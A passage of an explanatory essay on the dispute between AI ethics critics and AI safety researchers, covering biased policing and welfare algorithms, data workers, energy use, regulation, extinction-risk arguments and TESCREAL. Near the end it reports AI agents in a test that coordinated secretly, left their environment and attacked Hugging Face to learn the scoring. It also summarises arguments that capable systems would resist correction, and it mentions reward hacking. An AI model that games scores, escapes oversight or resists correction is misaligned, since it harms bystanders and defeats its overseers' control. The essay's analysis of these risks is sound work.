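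Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if patrols found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Those extra records went back into the data, and the algorithm's predictions steadily shifted more crime to the places it had already targeted. A mathematical study by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, presented at FAT* in 2018, showed that such a loop can eventually send every patrol to a district with only slightly more crime than its neighbour. To correct this, they proposed giving less weight to crimes found where police were already likely to be.

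PredPol objected that its predictions relied on crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and did not use drug arrests. Using victims' reports weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. A randomised trial in Los Angeles by Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols directed by the software and those directed by human analysts. The software may therefore have been no more biased than existing practice, but this is a weak defence against critics who object to existing practice. The software also performed poorly in Plainfield, New Jersey, where The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions in 2023 and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime.

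The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to select benefit claims for closer checks, and foreign nationality raised a claimant's risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials checking a claim were not told why the model had flagged it. They could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families received bills for tens of thousands of euros.

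By early 2021 the Dutch government estimated that it had wronged about 26,000 parents. It promised each at least €30,000, and the cabinet resigned that January. The national data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

An audit could have caught the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the rule that turned small mistakes into ruinous debts or given parents a way to contest the decision. Software was also only part of the problem. Officials had pursued some 300 families, all clients of one childminding agency, without using the model.

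### Data, computing power and research funding

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who had helped to organise protests at Google, set out the wider argument about power in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that the breakthroughs of the early 2010s came less from new ideas than from applying old techniques to huge datasets on powerful computers, which only a few companies had. Academics who want to work on the newest systems therefore need those companies' money, equipment or permission, and have a reason to avoid offending them. Critics call this corporate capture, and Whittaker compared it with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War.

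In AI Now's *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West recommended using competition law, setting firm limits on the use of data, and requiring companies to show that a product is safe before release. They warned that relying on audits could strengthen the largest companies, which can afford to run them and help define what counts as passing.

Funding figures only partly support the argument. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers in the later years. But industry-funded papers had more influence than their share suggests, since 12% of them were highly cited, compared with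 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

Citations may also reflect better equipment or better research, and the count probably misses much of the work by companies' own employees. The evidence for dependence on computing power is stronger than the evidence that donations change researchers' conclusions.

### Data workers

People also do much of the work that companies present as automatic. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, to label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. The labels were used to train a filter that kept such material out of ChatGPT. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover managers, benefits and infrastructure. The workers' pay was close to the legal minimum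 for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, so the complaint is mainly about the nature of the work and who keeps the proceeds, rather than illegal wages.

Content moderators, who remove violent or abusive posts, have made similar complaints. In a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were claimants, so the figure does not show how common the disorder is among all moderators, but it leaves little doubt that the work can cause serious injury.

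In 2024 the sociologist Milagros Miceli and partners including DAIR launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, which hired 15 data workers in several countries to research their own workplaces. In one contribution, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former moderator in Nairobi, described colleagues who turned to drugs to get through their shifts. Better counselling and pay would help these workers, but making the model's output fairer would not.

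### Energy and water

The environmental debate began with a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which supplied the carbon figure in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Google published better measurements in August 2025, reporting that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. At that rate, 50 prompts a day would use 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of a typical American household's electricity use.

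Critics such as the writer Andy Masley argue that campaigners therefore mislead people when they treat chatting with an AI as an environmental vice. Masley also found that Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) had overstated a planned Chilean data centre's water use, relative to the local population's, by a factor of more than 1,000. Hao traced the error to a confusion of units and corrected it.

Researchers reply that Google chose a flattering measure. It left out training, video generation and the water that power stations use. In July 2025 the French company Mistral, which used a broader life-cycle method, reported 45 millilitres of water for a page-length answer. An agent that works for hours also uses far more energy than one prompt.

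Total consumption matters more for policy than the consumption of individual prompts. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected roughly 945 by 2030. At FAccT in 2025, Sasha Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argued that greater efficiency could raise total consumption, because cheaper computing encourages more use. Masley is right about individual prompts, but his figures are not enough to decide whether a dry region should host another data centre.

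### Ethics washing and responsible-AI teams

Activists and employees have long disagreed about whether to change companies from inside or force them to change from outside. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, complained in 2019 of "ethics washing", the use of ethics language to avoid binding rules. He said industry members had got the group to drop the "red lines" he had drafted against certain uses of AI. Google provided more examples when it dissolved an outside ethics council in 2019, barely a week after announcing it, and when it deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms in February 2025.

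Companies built up responsible-AI teams, then cut many of them. Twitter dismissed most of its team in November 2022. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven and closed it in early 2023, though it kept a separate office of responsible AI. Meta broke up its team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to generative AI. These cuts, and Google's dismissal of its two ethics leads, show that such staff have little protection once their work becomes inconvenient or costly.

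Work inside companies has still changed products. In 2021 Twitter's team found that the site's automatic photo-cropping favoured white people and women, and the company largely abandoned the feature. Microsoft says it refused a California police department's request for real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

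The largest concessions came under outside pressure. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said of the 2020 pledges that the companies "got dragged kicking and screaming to this moment". Holmes (2026) reported in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* that more than 60 Milwaukee residents attended a hearing on the technology in February 2026, and the police chief stopped all use of it. But the chief can reverse that order, and San Francisco's voters have loosened their own city's controls. Gender Shades had combined outside pressure with inside work, since employees fixed what outsiders had exposed.

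### From the AI Bill of Rights to state laws

The community's clearest influence on US federal policy was the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the work, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped run the early fairness workshops, was a co-author. The blueprint set out five nonbinding principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

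In 2024 the Biden administration turned parts of it into rules for federal agencies, which had to either test any AI that affected people's rights or stop using it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules in January 2025. His administration's replacement rules dropped much of the language about equity but still required testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" uses.

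The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has prohibited social scoring, the untargeted scraping of face images to build databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but software that predicts where crime will happen, like PredPol's, generally remains legal. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, but the Act makes exceptions for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

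American states have filled some of the gap. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates against protected groups, and California applies its employment discrimination rules to automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but legislators postponed its effective date. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

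City and state bans on police use do not bind federal agencies. According to the privacy group EPIC (2026), immigration officers use facial recognition to check people's identity and citizenship, give them no way to opt out and keep the data for 15 years. In February 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill to stop this. A wider moratorium on federal use was first proposed in 2020 and reintroduced in September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*), but Congress has never passed it.

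## The dispute with AI safety researchers over extinction risk

Calls to stop AI also come from people who fear that it could kill everyone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 30,000 people signed. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the reaction to the letter as a sign of an "identity-based conflict" between people most worried about AI's existing effects and people most worried about its future ones.

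The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, and the paper's four listed authors objected. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but accused the signatories of fearmongering. They blamed this on longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They wanted lawmakers to address the exploitation of workers and their data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what they release. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

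### Why critics say AI is oversold

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, made a book-length case against AI hype in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for many unrelated technologies, and that vendors exaggerate what these can do so that employers will replace workers with them. They say the "boosters" who promise abundance and the "doomers" who predict extinction both wrongly assume that an all-powerful machine is coming, and so both advertise the companies that say they are building it. Bender and Hanna want people to ask instead what a product automates, how it was tested, and who gains or loses from its use.

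Their complaint about testing was strong when they first made it. In Scientific American in 2023, they pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4 solved new problems or had seen the answers in training, because the company would not describe its training data. People who feared extinction then cited the company's claims as evidence.

Gebru's argument is more political. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent, and of lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to control it. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards two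 days earlier, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026).

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru told Duran that the executives' coded message is a promise of utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and a threat of apocalypse if they do not. She also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single person, but that AI could.

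The voluntary standards fit Gebru's account, as does the lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Meta against a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. But the bill shows that fear of catastrophe can lead legislators to propose binding rules that companies dislike. The account is also hard to test, because Gebru suggested to Duran both that talk of doom helps companies that are about to sell shares to the public and that companies were now "using it as an excuse not to IPO". If the same motive can explain either decision, it is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

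### The argument for taking extinction seriously

Safety researchers reply that a warning may be true even if a company repeats it for selfish reasons. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning behind the concern about extinction in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Designers cannot specify exactly what they want. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running, gains resources and prevents changes to the goal, so a capable system is likely to do these things. If AI can improve AI, its abilities may grow quickly. When people notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct it, the system may resist, and by then it may be capable enough to stop them.

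Each of these steps is open to doubt, and most safety researchers do not treat extinction as certain. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. The figure is weak evidence, because expertise in building AI does not make someone a good forecaster. But the argument for working on extinction risk does not depend on a high probability, since people spend heavily to prevent much less likely disasters that would kill far fewer people.

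Both kinds of harm also share causes. Designers of a risk score want to predict crime but can only measure arrests. Developers train an AI agent to raise a score meant to reflect how well it does a task, and the agent may raise the score without doing the task, which safety researchers call reward hacking. In each case a system optimises a poor substitute for what people wanted, and a company under commercial pressure may release it before anyone has checked it properly. Independent testing and liability for harm would help with both problems.

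Some sceptics instead conclude from the same overlap that extinction need not come first. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argued that work on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse would also reduce long-term risks. This is only partly convincing, because a law on discriminatory hiring software would not help developers detect an agent that behaves well only while they are watching.

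Not everyone who gives these warnings has something to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, so it is odd to expect a self-interested industry to raise alarm about its own. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was about to join OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so he is less independent than Hinton, but he had become more pessimistic after long expecting AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe.

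### TESCREAL and the origins of the idea

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Émile Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. They traced the goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism** favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds.
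- **Extropianism** and **cosmism** look forward to the settlement of space and to new, "posthuman" kinds of mind.
- **Singularitarianism** expects a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Rationalism** is a community, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the far future.

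Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among people pursuing AGI, and that these people build systems that harm marginalised groups and then use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, because nobody can write a safety test for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

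The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this, agreeing that people in Silicon Valley who seem to disagree about everything often share assumptions that outsiders find strange. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who have different programmes within a shared framework of liberal democracy.

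Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the seven movements as one creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism, and large donors in the movement pay for malaria nets as well as AI research. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years, whatever they believe about future generations.

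The most damaging objection to the TESCREAL argument is that the history, even if Gebru and Torres are right about it, cannot settle whether a very capable system would escape human control. The history is better evidence about whom to trust and whose interests people have in mind when they promise to benefit "humanity". Their advice to build systems for defined tasks does not depend on the history. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also wants companies to build controllable "tool AI" instead of AGI.

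### Evidence on the distraction argument

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued in 2023 that such talk encourages countries to race for a supposedly all-powerful technology and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In September 2026, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* applied the argument to data centres and the use of AI in war.

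*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people, on how such narratives affect public opinion. Participants read five headlines about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were, or how much they would matter.

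Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first study, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The main exception was the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

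These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightened public forgets about everyday harms. But they measured the effect of a few headlines, not years of news coverage. They also cannot show what happens to research grants or a legislature's limited time, which many critics worry about most.

Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, told Democracy Now! (2025) that when senators asked Altman in 2023 about jobs, copyright and the environment, he steered them towards rogue systems that did not yet exist. She said all of them then turned from current regulation to future regulation. "All" is an exaggeration, since a month after the hearing Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who had led it, introduced a bill to let people sue companies over harms from generative AI.

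Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises and find it "largely unsupported". They attribute the surge of investment to ChatGPT, and executives' prominence to the wealth and power they already had. They point out that politicians kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. But they accept that some trade-offs exist, since removing bias from a dataset may do little about extinction.

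Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Much of the paper's evidence on attention and funding comes from a single 2023 analysis. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots, which suggests that a legislature can deal with both.

A British decision supports the critics better. Talk of extinction had helped to create the UK's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, one of the AI ethics community's main subjects. But a change in the politics of security may explain the decision just as well as fear of rogue AI does.

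Individual politicians can take up concerns from both camps. Bender and Hanna attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI in a May 2026 episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Sanders had also called for a national moratorium on new data centres a few months earlier.

### Imitation, mathematics and the Hugging Face break-in

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller gave a precise version of the view that language models only imitate. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. They asked readers to imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the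 patterns, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

Critics of this argument suspect that patterns in text carry more information about the world than it implies. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Othello is far simpler than the real world, but the result shows that a model trained on sequences can learn more than which symbols tend to follow which. Developers also train newer systems on whether their code runs or their answers are correct, so these systems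 learn from more than text.

The broader claim that models only recombine what they have read became untenable in 2026. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much computing time a basic logic problem must take. The model could not have copied the answer, since nobody had found it before. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the work included a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler versions within days. Bender and Hanna's 2023 objection that outsiders could not test such claims does not apply to a proof that anyone can check.

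Cryptography provides a similar case. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, which experts had missed in two years of studying the scheme. Two months earlier, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) had quoted Bender describing companies' warnings about their own products as a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The companies have since substantiated those claims, at least for mathematics and cryptography.

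This evidence does not prove that a model means anything by its words, because Bender and Koller's definition of meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, and a correct proof does not reveal whether its producer had any. The evidence does show that the question matters less for safety than it once seemed to, because a system can be dangerous without understanding language in Bender and Koller's sense. Success in mathematics also does not guarantee reliable work in a hospital or a benefits office, where nobody can check each answer by computer.

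The break-in at Hugging Face bears more directly on loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's platform while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

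Rogue behaviour by AI agents has therefore now occurred, although many critics in 2023 called it a fantasy about future machines. The agents coordinated, left their test environment and harmed an outside company without being told to. But METR's account describes large-scale reward hacking and does not show agents trying to seize power or harm people. Such behaviour is still some way from causing human extinction, and the incident alone does not show how far.

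The incident also supports part of Gebru's case. A system that attacks a bystander during a test is faulty and unreliable by any ordinary standard, and she proposed holding companies liable under existing law. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Co-authors, joint statements and common ground

The two groups are less separate than they appear from their public arguments. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classified each paper by its keywords, and each author by the keywords in all their papers. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group.

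The 83.1% figure appears to leave out authors with a mixed record, who made up 51% of those with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller also reported that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the count covers only specialists. For every 100 collaborations between two safety specialists, there would then be about 77 between two ethics specialists and 36 between the two groups, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%.

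Specialists collaborate within their own group more than chance would predict, since random pairing in the same proportions would put only about half of their collaborations within one group. But the study is not evidence that four-fifths of all collaboration in the field stays on one side. The 51% figure is also uncertain, because one stray keyword is enough to classify an author as "mixed", and only 9.5% of papers combined terms from both lists.

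People from both sides have also signed the same statement. In 2023 FAccT's executive committee called on policymakers to use existing research on designing, auditing and resisting AI systems, and more than 250 members of the community signed the statement. They included Gebru, Buolamwini and the safety researchers David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers extinction very likely. The statement did not mention extinction, so people who disagreed about that risk could still agree that governments should act on present harms.

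The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another signatory, has tried to connect present harms to existential risk. *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, some present harms are early stages of an existential risk. This makes the AI ethics community's work relevant to the safety argument, although critics who reject the whole framework of existential risk may not welcome the connection. Kasirzadeh also has to explain why societies would not recover, given that they have recovered from many earlier crises.

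The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to bring the groups together in person and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller welcomed it but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

The two camps have cooperated more easily against a common opponent. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute both opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AI Now wanted to protect rules on issues such as automated hiring, while the institute was also concerned about catastrophic risks, but both needed states to keep the power to regulate AI.

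Some critics have moved closer to the safety side as AI has improved. In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to the pause letter in AI Snake Oil with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, complaining that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen". In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. There they call AI transformative, expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will change too slowly for superintelligence to remake society overnight. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.
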